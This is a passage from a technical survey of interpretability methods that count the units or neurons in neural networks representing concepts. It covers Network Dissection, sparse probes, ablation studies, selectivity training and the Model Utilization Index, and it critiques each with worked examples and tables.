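Once a layer reaches the limit on unique concepts, the number of units per concept depends on how many of the extra units are detectors. Suppose a layer has 100 unique concepts at both 768 and 2,048 units, and half of its units are detectors at both widths. The average concept then has 3.8 detectors in the narrower layer and 10.2 in the wider one, which is 0.5% of the width in both. If the number of detectors instead stays at 384, the average concept has 3.8 detectors at both widths, and its share of the layer falls from 0.5% to 0.19%.

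Dividing by the width is fair only in the first case. For the widest layers, Bau and colleagues report only that the number of unique concepts levelled off, so their experiment doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. But because that number eventually stops growing with width, dividing it by the width puts very wide layers at a disadvantage.

### Which architecture has the most detectors?

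Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of five architectures. ResNet-152 had the most unique concepts, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But when they divided the number of unique concepts by the number of units, VGG-16 came first. (Hu and colleagues, who counted in a different way, also ranked VGG16 above ResNet50 in 2020.)

The two rankings are compatible because the layers differ so much in width. ResNet-152 has 2,048 channels in its last layer and VGG-16 has 512, so ResNet-152 could have more than three times as many unique concepts and still have a lower ratio.

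Zhou and colleagues prefer the plain number because it better reflects how many different concepts a network covers, though they note that it might be biased towards large networks. AlexNet's last layer has only 256 units, so it can't have more than 256 unique concepts, and the widening experiment suggests that it would score higher with more units. Widening a layer can raise the plain number, but it lowers the ratio once the number of concepts levels off.

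Bau and colleagues suggest that deeper architectures allow greater interpretability. The top and bottom of the ranking fit this, but GoogLeNet has fewer unique concepts than the shallower VGG-16, and DenseNet-161 has fewer than the shallower ResNet-152. The networks differ in too many ways for this comparison to show the effect of depth.

Training, like architecture, affects how many unique concepts a network's units match. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalization to AlexNet, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of unique concepts fell significantly. They suspect that batch normalization makes it easy for the network to rotate its layers during training. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 both use batch normalization and still rank highest, so something else in their design or training must outweigh the effect. The random starting weights seem to matter little, since three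 more AlexNets that differed only in those weights had similar numbers.

The training images also affect the count. Networks trained on scenes have more unique concepts than networks trained on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the many objects in a scene, which a network may need to detect to recognise the scene. But the labels may also favour scene networks. Broden has 468 scene labels, and 135 of the 204 unique concepts in Doumanoglou's ResNet18 are scenes, the kind of category the network had learned to recognise. An AlexNet trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour.

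The other biases that Zhou and colleagues list mostly make the method miss concepts:

- Broden lacks some concepts, such as the corner of a room.
- A unit may detect something more specific than any label. If it responds only to the legs of wooden stools, its IoU for "chair" will be low.
- Several units may represent a concept together, although none of them matches it alone.
- The enlarged feature maps may be a few pixels out of place.

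The third bias is the most serious for comparing architectures, because a network that spreads each concept over a group of units could separate the concepts well and still have few detectors.

### Thirty-seven units for "airplane"

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) doubts that networks store human concepts in single units. In his view, a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or changing the unit affects how the network handles the concept. Network Dissection tests only the first condition, and he finds even that evidence weak.

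He points out that the best examples in the 2017 study reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and that Bau and colleagues don't justify their much lower cut-off of 0.04. He says that even in ResNet, their most interpretable network, only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. Some concepts match many units: "airplane" matches up to 37.

A low IoU can understate how closely a unit matches a concept. Because the active region is so small, a unit that is active only on airplanes would score just 0.25 if airplanes covered 2% of the pixels. An IoU of 0.3 therefore does not necessarily mean, as Freiesleben takes it to, that the unit and the concept match to only 30%. Even a score of 0.04 is well above chance. However, each unit gets the best of 1,197 labels, so some units will pass the cut-off without a close connection to any concept.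 The rotated AlexNet still had a fifth of its unique concepts, which suggests that the cut-off is not very strict.

In the ResNet18 that Doumanoglou and colleagues studied, 81% of the units in the last convolutional layer were detectors, so the claim that few units pass doesn't hold for every ResNet.

The 37 airplane units are harder to dismiss. They may not all detect the same thing, since Zhou and colleagues show that units with the same label can respond to objects that look quite different. One unit might respond to airliners in the sky and another to propeller planes on the ground, but Broden has only the label "airplane" for both. With finer labels, each concept would have fewer units. The units could also be redundant. In either case, Freiesleben is right that the network has no single unit for "airplane". A count of unique concepts hides this because it counts 37 detectors for one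 concept the same as one.

His objection about function also stands, because matching units to labels involves no intervention on the network. But he also infers from experiments with removing units that ResNet would probably recognise airplanes almost as well with all 37 units removed, which doesn't follow if the units can stand in for one another.

### Testing the score

Whatever the cut-off, the method works only if the right label scores higher than the wrong ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this for IoU and 17 other scores with two simple checks, both starting from a label that fits a unit well. In the first, they randomly removed half of the label's occurrences, which makes it too specific. In the second, they added the label to random inputs until it occurred twice as often, which makes it too general. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

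If a unit is active on exactly the 100 pictures labelled "dog", its IoU for "dog" is 1. The IoU falls to 50/100 if half of those pictures lose the label, and to 100/200 if another 100 pictures gain it. The share of the unit's active pictures that have the label also falls to 0.5 in the first case but stays at 1 in the second, so that score doesn't show when a label is too general.

Accuracy, the share of pictures on which the unit and the label agree, barely changes when a rare concept loses labels. If only 10 of 10,000 pictures show the concept and 5 of them lose their label, accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9995. Oikarinen and colleagues require a fall of more than 0.001, so this one is too small to count.

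A score passes if it falls enough for more than 90% of the units in every version of the checks. Only five of the 18 scores pass: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. On real units, IoU fell in 93.6% of cases when labels were missing and in 99.8% when there were extra labels.

Correlation did better than IoU in another test of the five scores. Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose concept is known, such as those in a classifier's last layer, where each unit stands for one class. They measured how consistently each score ranked the correct pairs of unit and concept above the incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0, correlation reached 0.88 and IoU 0.81. IoU probably does worse because it ignores how far a unit's activation exceeds the threshold, and no single threshold suits every unit.

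These results support IoU as a way of choosing labels, but they don't validate the 0.04 cut-off or comparing networks by the number of labels.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) replaces the fixed cut-off with a statistical significance test. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one concept, such as one's grandmother. Knauer and Rodner looked for such units in TabPFN, a pretrained network that makes predictions from tables. The tables covered emergency department visits, and the concepts were groups of diagnoses.

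For each unit and concept, they calculate the mutual information between the unit's activation and the presence of the concept. They then rank all the units by this number. If a unit has rank r among N units, its saliency for the concept is

saliency = −ln(r / N).

TabPFN has 2,304 units in its 12 layers, so the best unit for a concept has a saliency of ln(2304), or 7.74. Selectivity is the unit's saliency for the concept divided by the sum of its saliencies for all concepts. A unit that is salient for only one concept has a selectivity close to 1.

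For each of four prediction tasks, Knauer and Rodner chose the pair of unit and concept with the best combination of the two scores. The ranks in the table are based on the saliencies.

| Prediction task | Concept | Rank of the unit | Saliency | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 5 | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 7 | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
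| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 7 | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 1 | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four results were significant, but most units were neither salient nor selective, and none had a selectivity above 0.73. Knauer and Rodner conclude that some units are moderately selective but none are grandmother cells. Their test assumes that the scores are independent, which is doubtful because units in successive layers influence one another and some diagnoses are subgroups of others.

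Only selectivity can make a result significant. The lowest p-value saliency can give is 1/N, for the unit ranked first. Knauer and Rodner correct for the number of comparisons by multiplying the p-value by 2 × N × C, where C is the number of concepts. The lowest possible value becomes 2C, which is always above 1, so no unit can be significant through its saliency. This is why the unit ranked first for transport accidents has a p-value of 1.00.

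The two scores help find units to study within one network, but they are less suitable for comparing architectures. Because saliency is based on ranks, every network has a unit with the highest possible saliency for each concept, even if none of its units carries much information about that concept. The highest possible saliency also grows with the number of units. Selectivity depends on the list of concepts, because its average over C concepts is 1/C, which is 0.5 for two concepts and 0.05 for twenty.

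## Probing and removing units

Network Dissection scores each unit alone, so it misses any concept that a layer represents only through a combination of units. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a layer's activations, can combine units, and researchers can count the units involved by limiting how many the probe may use. Removing units from the network gives a different count, the number of units the network itself needs to recognise the concept.

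### Counting with a limited probe

If a layer's units have activations a₁, a₂ and so on up to a_N, a linear probe calculates

score = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_N a_N

and predicts that the concept is present if the score is above zero. The researcher trains the weights w and the constant b on labelled examples and leaves the network unchanged. A k-unit probe (or k-sparse probe) is one with at most k nonzero weights.

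Accuracy usually rises steeply with the first few units and then flattens out. The count for a concept is the smallest k at which the probe's accuracy is within a chosen margin of that of a probe using the whole layer. Suppose that in a layer of 512 units a probe reaches 80% accuracy with one unit, 90% with four, 94% with 16 and 95% with all of them. With a margin of five percentage points, the concept needs four units, or 0.8% of the layer. With a margin of one point, it needs 16, or 3.1%.

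Choosing the units is harder. There are about 22 million ways to pick three units out of 512, so researchers mostly use shortcuts. They may rank units by how much their average activation differs between inputs with and without the concept, or by the size of their weights in a probe trained on all the units. They may also drop the units with the smallest weights, retrain the probe and repeat. A shortcut can miss the best set, so the count it gives is only an upper bound on the number of units needed.

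### Single filters against combinations

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tried this with the labelled images from Network Dissection, mainly on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. In the segmentation task, the probe marks the pixels that show the concept, using a weighted sum of the units' active regions. In the classification task, it decides whether the concept appears anywhere in the image, using each unit's average activation.

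In the last convolutional layer, a probe that used all the units did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts in segmentation and 88.1% in classification. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training images or, in segmentation, very small objects. The probe probably overfitted or trained badly in these cases, so they are weak evidence that one unit captures the concept best.

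Fong and Vedaldi then varied the number of units in that layer, which has 256:

| Task | Concepts | Units at which performance levels off | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Materials and object parts | 8 | 3% |
| Segmentation | Objects | 16 | 6% |
| Segmentation | Colours | 128 | 50% |
| Classification | Scenes | about 15 | 6% |
| Classification | Most categories | at most 50 | at most 20% |

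The count for colours is probably as high as 128 units because the last layer retains only faint traces of colour, spread over many units, rather than because colour is especially important there. Probes for most concepts improved from layer to layer, but those for colours didn't. A concept can therefore have a high count even when the layer hardly represents it, and a layer's average depends on how many such concepts are on the list.

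The count of eight for materials and parts is also doubtful. Performance fell when the probe used more than eight units, and Fong and Vedaldi attribute the drop to less stable training. The peak may therefore reflect where training became less stable rather than how many units hold the relevant information.

Many units were the best one for several concepts. About 15% of the filters in the first layer were best for at least 20 of the 682 segmentation concepts, while a substantial portion in most layers were never best for any. Some of this sharing is unavoidable, since 682 concepts divided among 64 filters is about 11 each. But some of it makes sense because the concepts are related. For example, one filter in the last convolutional layer responds to the torsos of farm animals, and fits sheep, horses and cows.

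Combining units improved the scores two- to fourfold in networks trained on class labels, and five- to sixfold in networks trained without them, such as those that learn which sounds go with an image. Counting single detectors therefore puts networks trained without labels at a disadvantage.

Using 16 units later became a convention. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses 16-filter probes as a baseline because Fong and Vedaldi found that number best for objects. But 16 units are 6% of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and would be 0.8% of a layer with 2,048 units. A number chosen for one network may be too small or larger than necessary for another.

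### Larger language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested for over 100 properties of text, such as its language, parts of speech and facts about the people it mentions, and reduced k, the number of neurons a probe could use, from 256 to one.

A single neuron was nearly enough to detect some properties, such as French text or the programming language Go. For two-word phrases such as "social security", many single neurons could tell the phrase from others that share one of its words, but they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase in the data, because each neuron responds to different unrelated phrases and only the right phrase activates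 all three strongly. This is an example of superposition, and Gurnee and colleagues believe it was the first found in a real language model.

Larger models needed fewer neurons on average for the same quality of prediction, but the trend varied by property. Programming languages and facts about people could be predicted from fewer neurons as the models grew. The number of neurons needed for parts of speech and two-word phrases hardly changed. For some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons.

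Gurnee and colleagues suggest two ways that a larger model can change the number of neurons a concept uses. It can dedicate a neuron to something a smaller model represents only with a combination of neurons, which lowers the count. It can also split a general concept into finer ones, which raises the count. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting in online posts. A probe for "capitals" then needs several neurons, but each has a clearer meaning than before, so in this case a higher count goes with a more interpretable network.

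Dividing by the number of neurons hides these differences. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, so a concept that needs one neuron in both needs a share of the neurons more than forty times smaller in the largest model.

### What the count leaves out

The number of neurons a probe needs doesn't show why it needs them. The concept may be in superposition, or it may be a union of narrower concepts, as "athlete" would be if the model had one neuron per sport. It may also be a combination of independent concepts. A probe for "living female football player" might need three neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing football, and each could be perfectly selective.

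The count also depends on which examples without the concept are used. If a researcher trains a probe to tell politicians' names from random words, a neuron that responds to any person will do well. If the other examples are names of people who aren't politicians, a neuron for politics in general will do well. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly in their test data. But titles made up less than half of the text that activated it, and the rest was section headings.

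The choice of probe raises a further problem. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied a multilingual version of BERT in which each layer represents a word by 768 numbers, and they counted each number as a neuron. For 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer, they compared two established probes, each with its own way of ranking neurons. One, from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), ranks neurons by their weights in a linear probe. The other assumes that activations follow bell curves and adds the most helpful neuron at each step.

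In about half of the combinations, one probe did better with randomly chosen neurons, or with its lowest-ranked neurons, than the other did with its top-ranked neurons. The bell-curve probe was usually more accurate, but it was also better at memorising arbitrary labels for individual words. So a probe that needs fewer neurons than another may just be better at learning. Comparisons between networks must at least use the same probe throughout, and its assumptions may still suit one network better.

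### Readable but not used

Antverg and Belinkov also warn that the network may not use the information a probe can read from it. To test this, they changed the top-ranked neurons and checked whether the model's output changed.

Setting neurons to zero had surprisingly little effect. In most settings, the model could lose about 400 of the 768 neurons in its second layer, or 52%, without any change in its output. In layers 7 and 12 the number was 200 to 300. The test was easy, though, because the model could see every word. It only had to reproduce a word already in its input, and it might have been less robust if it had had to guess a hidden one.

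Moving the neurons towards different values worked much better. To change a Spanish word's gender, the researchers shifted its neurons in the direction from the average for one gender to the average for the other. Shifting 50 neurons in the second layer changed the gender of 37% of the words and left them otherwise the same. Setting the same 50 to zero never did this and caused errors in only 1% of cases. The shifting test therefore indicates that the model uses these neurons for gender, even though the zeroing test indicates that it hardly uses them at all.

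The best neurons to shift were those with the largest difference in average activation, but this simple ranking usually did worse than the other two for probing. The neurons most useful for probing a property only partly overlap with those the model relies on.

### Neurons associated with hallucination

Later work found even smaller shares of neurons. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six language models for neurons that predict hallucination, meaning a plausible but false answer. They collected true and false answers to trivia questions and measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They then trained a linear probe on these measurements, with a penalty on weight size that pushes most weights to exactly zero, and kept the neurons that predicted false answers.

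These neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of the total. A probe using them identified false answers to trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. They mostly worked on other kinds of questions too, including questions about things that don't exist, although in one model they did worse than random neurons on those questions.

The shares are hard to compare between models. Mistral-7B's share is 17 times as high as that of Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, but its probe is also 8 percentage points more accurate. With a stricter penalty, Mistral's probe might have matched the accuracy of Llama's with far fewer neurons. Comparisons between learned masks have the same weakness when the masks don't preserve the networks' behaviour equally well.

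Gao and colleagues also amplified the activations of the selected neurons, which generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading information, abandon correct answers under pressure and obey harmful instructions. The increase wasn't steady in every model. The results show that these neurons can influence behaviour, but not that the models depend on them in particular.

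Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested whether the selection is unique. They repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B, one of the original six models, and in a medical version of it, using only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. Prediction worked again, with nine neurons for trivia in Gemma 3 4B. The original share of 0.01% would be about 35 neurons in that model, so changing the procedure reduced the count to about a quarter.

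There is strong evidence that the selected set of neurons is not unique. In three searches on different collections of questions, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the set. This kind of weight penalty tends to keep one of several correlated neurons and drop the others, more or less arbitrarily. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the search on resampled data, the selections had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.45 to 0.69. Under a different penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the selected neurons ranked at the top.

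Probes could perform the same task using different neurons. The neurons selected on general web questions did not overlap with those selected on biomedical questions. Yet the probe trained on web questions scored 0.81 on biomedical questions, compared with 0.97 for the probe trained on biomedical questions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Switching off the nine neurons selected for trivia lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues consider this a real causal effect, but switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered the share to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop isn't specific to the selected neurons. They also didn't switch off the correlated neurons together with the selected ones to test whether the correlated ones act as substitutes.

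### Why a few units can be enough and none necessary

Adding a third unit to the earlier pair of identical "dog" units shows how being enough differs from being necessary. Suppose all three have the value 1 on every picture of a dog and 0 on every other picture. The network adds up the three values and classifies the picture as a dog if the sum exceeds a threshold. Consider three networks that differ only in this threshold:

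| Threshold | Units a probe needs | Units the network needs | Units whose removal alone does harm | Removals needed to stop recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

A probe needs only one unit in each of the three networks, because each unit identifies dogs perfectly. With a threshold of 0.5, any one unit is also enough for the network to recognise dogs. Because the units are redundant, no single one is necessary, and we have to remove all three before the network stops recognising dogs.

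With a threshold of 2.5, every unit is necessary. The activations are the same as before, so no probe could detect the difference, which is in how the network processes them afterwards.

Redundancy therefore affects comparisons between architectures. A more redundant architecture will have a lower usage rate if we count only units whose removal alone does harm, but it may have the same rate as others if we count the units a probe needs.

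Gurnee and colleagues may have found an example of this in real models. When they set one French neuron to zero, the prediction error (loss) on French text rose by 8% in the smallest model and by only 0.2% in the largest. A single neuron is enough to detect French in both models, but the largest depends on it far less, perhaps because other neurons do similar work. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a limited probe tends to miss such neurons because a second copy adds nothing to the probe's accuracy.

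### Do selective units matter more?

In image classifiers, the debate about removal began with selectivity. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured it for each unit as

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r),

where m is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and r is its average on all other classes. A unit with averages of 0.8 and 0.2 has a selectivity of 0.6. They removed units one at a time and found that selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network's accuracy fell. This cast doubt on the practice of studying selective units to understand how a network works.

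But overall accuracy can hide damage to individual classes. If a unit matters for only one of 1,000 classes, removing it can't lower overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, even if the network never recognises that class again. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore looked at each class separately. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much its removal lowers overall accuracy. However, removing a single unit could significantly damage accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity predicted this damage well.

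Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended this to groups of units in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one alone hurt the network's performance on that class. They then measured how well the network could tell images of the class from other images, in a balanced test where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

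The full network scored 81.4% on "ski resort". Without the four most important units, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and treetops, it scored 64.0%, and without the top 20 it scored 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 classes hardly changed, falling from 53.3% to 52.6%. With only those 20 units kept and the other 492 removed, the network still scored 77.7% on ski resorts. The results for other classes were similar on average.

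In this layer, about 4% of the units are nearly enough to recognise a class, and the network can barely recognise it without them. There can't be much redundancy outside this group, or the network could still recognise the class using the other units. The ranking wouldn't have worked in the three-unit network with a threshold of 0.5, because removing any one unit has no effect.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a small count can describe what a network uses. But the classes share units. With 20 units for each of 365 classes, the average unit is among the most important for 14 classes. The test is also easier than the network's normal task, because it only requires separating one class from the rest. When only the 20 units for ski resorts were kept, the network's accuracy over all classes fell to about 2%.

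### Training for or against selectivity

Even if selective units are important in trained networks, a network may not need them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed selectivity directly by adding a term for the units' average selectivity to the training loss. The sign of this term determines whether training rewards or penalises selective units.

On CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity in a ResNet20 by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy. Reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. On a small version of ImageNet, a ResNet18 with less selective units was over 2 points more accurate than usual. Training for more selectivity lowered accuracy in all the networks they tried. So the networks can distinguish classes through combinations of unselective units, and the selectivity of ordinary networks doesn't show that they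 need it.

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, had more success making units selective, but only in the last convolutional layer. They gave every pair of class and filter a gate between 0 and 1. During part of the training, the network multiplies each filter's activation by its gate for the image's correct class, which blocks most filters that belong to other classes. Training adjusts the gates along with the network's weights and adds a penalty if the sum of the gates exceeds a limit. Every filter has to keep a fully open gate for at least one class. The rest of the training, and all testing, uses no gates.

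On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 trained this way reached 91.9% accuracy, against 91.7% with ordinary training. The average gate value was 0.1. With ten classes, this means that each filter belongs to exactly one class, and a class has about six of the layer's 64 filters. On ImageNet, which has almost twice as many classes as a ResNet18 has filters in that layer, accuracy was about 2 points lower than with ordinary training (67.8% against 69.8%).

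These results are compatible with those of Leavitt and Morcos, who changed selectivity throughout the network. Class-specific filters probably do less harm at the end of the network, which has to separate the classes anyway, than in early layers, where every class can use the same edge detectors. Both studies also show that selectivity can change a lot while the architecture stays the same. Researchers who compare two architectures by their unit counts therefore need to train both in the same way, and even then the result may not hold for another way of training.

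Liang and colleagues also tested whether the reserved filters were necessary. When they removed the filters reserved for "plane", the network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary ResNet20 still recognised them after losing the 10% of its filters most active on planes. They conclude that reserved filters are indispensable because the other filters respond mainly to other classes.

The comparison isn't quite fair because the filters were chosen differently, though the numbers removed were probably similar. In the gated network, the gates identified the filters that training had assigned to planes. In the ordinary ResNet20, Liang and colleagues chose the most active filters, which aren't necessarily the most important. The ordinary VGG-16 in the 2020 study nearly lost the ability to recognise a class after the researchers removed 4% of a layer's units, chosen by the damage their removal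 caused. An ordinary ResNet20 might also fail on planes if its filters were chosen that way.

The filters are also indispensable as a group, though not necessarily individually. In networks where Liang and colleagues fixed the gates in advance, filters for different classes were almost uncorrelated, but filters for the same class were highly correlated. One "plane" filter could well replace another, in which case removing just one would do little harm.

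## Measures based on which units are active

Running a network on ordinary inputs and recording which units respond takes much less work than removing units or using probes. Removal requires a separate experiment for every unit or group, and probes require labelled examples. Researchers have used these records to estimate how much of a language model is active during a task, and to trace paths through image models.

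### The Model Utilization Index

In *Model Utility Law*, Cao, Ying and colleagues (2025) introduced the Model Utilization Index (MUI), the share of a language model's neurons that contribute most to its answers on a set of test questions. They regard it as a measure of the effort behind a score. They consider the model with the lower MUI more capable when two models do equally well.

The neurons belong to the fully connected part of each transformer layer. While the model writes a token, each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers, v, by its activation, a, and adds the result to the model's running total. At the end, the model compares the total with a list u for every token in its vocabulary to get that token's score. Leaving out some rescaling, a neuron's direct contribution to the score is

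contribution = a × (v · u),

where v · u means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. For every token of an answer, Cao and colleagues select the thousandth of the neurons in each layer with the highest contributions. Then

MUI = (number of neurons selected at least once) / (number of neurons in total).

A second version uses the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons and selects the 50 strongest in each layer.

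The MUI differs from a unit usage rate. In the table of ticks with a row for each concept and a column for each unit, the usage rate is the average share of a row that has ticks. If each row is a token instead, the MUI is the share of columns with at least one tick. The rule always selects one neuron in a thousand, so every row has the same number of ticks, and a single token has an MUI of 0.1% in any model. The index grows only when other tokens add new neurons. It therefore measures how much the selected neurons vary from token to token, not how many are active at once.

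The selected neurons vary little from question to question. GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, has 1,319 test questions. If the neurons were selected at random, the MUI would be 73% even if every answer were only one token long. For the six models below, it is between 2.3% and 6.0%.

### Share and ability

Cao and colleagues mainly compared models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven benchmarks for maths, science, programming and general knowledge. The table shows results for GSM8K and for MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The last column is the MUI multiplied by the model's total number of neurons, which is calculated from its published design.

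| Model | Neurons in total | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K MUI (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) | MMLU MUI (%) | Neurons selected on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 352,000 | 11.9 | 6.0 | 45.3 | 27.4 | 97,000 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 352,000 | 25.8 | 4.3 | 48.2 | 17.6 | 62,000 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 352,000 | 58.7 | 3.7 | 58.3 | 21.3 | 75,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 459,000 | 86.5 | 3.5 | 64.4 | 18.0 | 83,000 |
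| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 530,000 | 84.5 | 2.3 | 71.3 | 17.7 | 94,000 |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 602,000 | 82.3 | 2.6 | 73.3 | 14.6 | 88,000 |

More accurate models tend to have a lower MUI. For eight models and all the benchmarks except MMLU taken together, Cao and colleagues fitted the curve

MUI = 26.049 − 3.534 × ln(P),

where P is performance in percent. They call this relationship the Utility Law. Doubling the performance lowers the MUI by about 2.4 percentage points, and at 100% the curve reaches 9.77%. They suggest that this may be the lowest utilization one can expect of a model, though they warn that the value may not be precise.

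The value depends on the number of questions, so it can't be a property of language models in general. Adding questions to the combined benchmarks can raise but not lower the number of neurons selected at least once. Gemma2 has an MUI of 0.9% on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, and 14.6% on MMLU.

The result also depends heavily on dividing by the number of neurons. The three more accurate models in the table also have more neurons. Among the five models other than Vicuna, the number of neurons selected on MMLU rises with accuracy almost without exception, from 62,000 in Llama-2 to about 90,000 in Qwen2.5 and Gemma2. Measured by this raw count, the same experiment would suggest that more capable models use more neurons. The raw count isn't neutral either, since a wider layer has more neurons in its top thousandth.

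The relationship also has exceptions within the original measure. On HumanEval, Llama-3.1 has the highest MUI of the six models (1.5%), although it solves more than four times as many problems as Vicuna, whose MUI is 1.3%. A single model doesn't follow the curve during training either. Cao and colleagues measured OLMo-2-7B at eight points in training, from 0.5 trillion to about 4 trillion tokens. Its accuracy rose on all seven benchmarks, and on six of them its MUI was higher at the end than at the beginning. On MMLU, for example, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 59.2% and MUI from 16.7% to 24.0%. Cao and colleagues call a joint rise "accumulating" and treat it as a sign that the model needs more training. MUI fell on most benchmarks late in training, but only after rising for much longer.

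A model can also have a low MUI because it has become worse. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in maths, has an accuracy of 29.1% and an MUI of 3.7%, compared with 66.0% and 6.6% for the general version. Cao and colleagues call a fall in both accuracy and MUI "collapsing" and write that they observed it only in models they had trained on the test questions, but their table shows it in Qwen2.5-Math too. So the MUI can't be used to judge ability without also looking at accuracy.

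### Effort or variety?

Cao and colleagues found that the hardest maths problems had a lower MUI than a mixture of all difficulty levels, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the index measured effort. They found no significant difference in MUI between correct and incorrect answers, or between long and short texts.

More varied questions did raise the MUI. About 600 questions covering maths, programming and general tasks gave as high an MUI as 1,200 questions from one of these areas. This is expected of a measure that counts new neurons, and Cao and colleagues propose using it to assess how diverse a data set is for a given model. *EffiEval* (2025) uses the index to choose a small set of test questions that activates as many different neurons as possible.

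Cao and colleagues also suggest that their law explains the success of mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their parts, called experts, for each token. But the MUI counts the neurons used across all tokens, and developers usually train such models to spread tokens evenly over the experts, which should raise the MUI. The DeepSeek models in the comparison don't test this, because they are ordinary dense models trained on the output of a mixture-of-experts model.

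Their test of whether MUI helps rank models is partly circular. They divided each model's accuracy by the square root of its MUI and compared the resulting order of nine models with a reference order. The average rank correlation was 0.894, compared with 0.864 for accuracy alone. But they had put together the reference order by hand, guided by the plot of performance against MUI, so a measure that includes MUI would naturally agree with it a little better.

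Cao and colleagues take a low share to mean that a model is capable, not that it is interpretable. Their experiments don't show that people understand such a model any better.

### Changing the threshold and the model size

Selecting a fixed proportion of neurons is meant to keep the MUI independent of model size. Cao and colleagues also tried selecting the top 15 neurons in each layer instead of the top thousandth. Vicuna has about 11,000 neurons per layer, so 15 is more than a thousandth, and its MUI on GSM8K rose from 6.0% to 7.5%. Qwen2.5 has about 19,000 per layer, so 15 is less than a thousandth, and its MUI fell from 2.3% to 2.0%. The change in selection rule alone raised the ratio between the two models' MUIs from 2.6 to 3.8.

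Selecting the ten neurons per layer with the highest activation, rather than selecting neurons by contribution, changed the models' ranking by MUI. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 went from nearly the lowest MUI of the five models to the highest (19.6%), although it was also the most accurate.

Cao and colleagues nevertheless report an average rank correlation of 0.92 between their original rule and alternative ones. They conclude that the trend is relatively consistent, though they acknowledge that other ways of choosing neurons produce more outliers. The 0.92 figure must come mainly from differences between benchmarks, since MUI is high on MMLU and low on HumanEval under any rule. If we use their tables to compare the five models on each benchmark separately, the correlation between the original rule and the one based on activation ranges from −0.4 to 0.9 and averages less than 0.2.

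The results for larger models are also mixed:

| Model family | Parameters (billions) | MMLU accuracy (%) | MMLU MUI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 7 → 13 | 45.3 → 50.9 | 27.4 → 26.7 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 7 → 13 | 48.2 → 53.6 | 17.6 → 16.5 |
| Qwen1.5-Chat | 7 → 14 | 58.3 → 65.4 | 21.3 → 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 7 → 14 | 71.3 → 77.2 | 17.7 → 31.1 |
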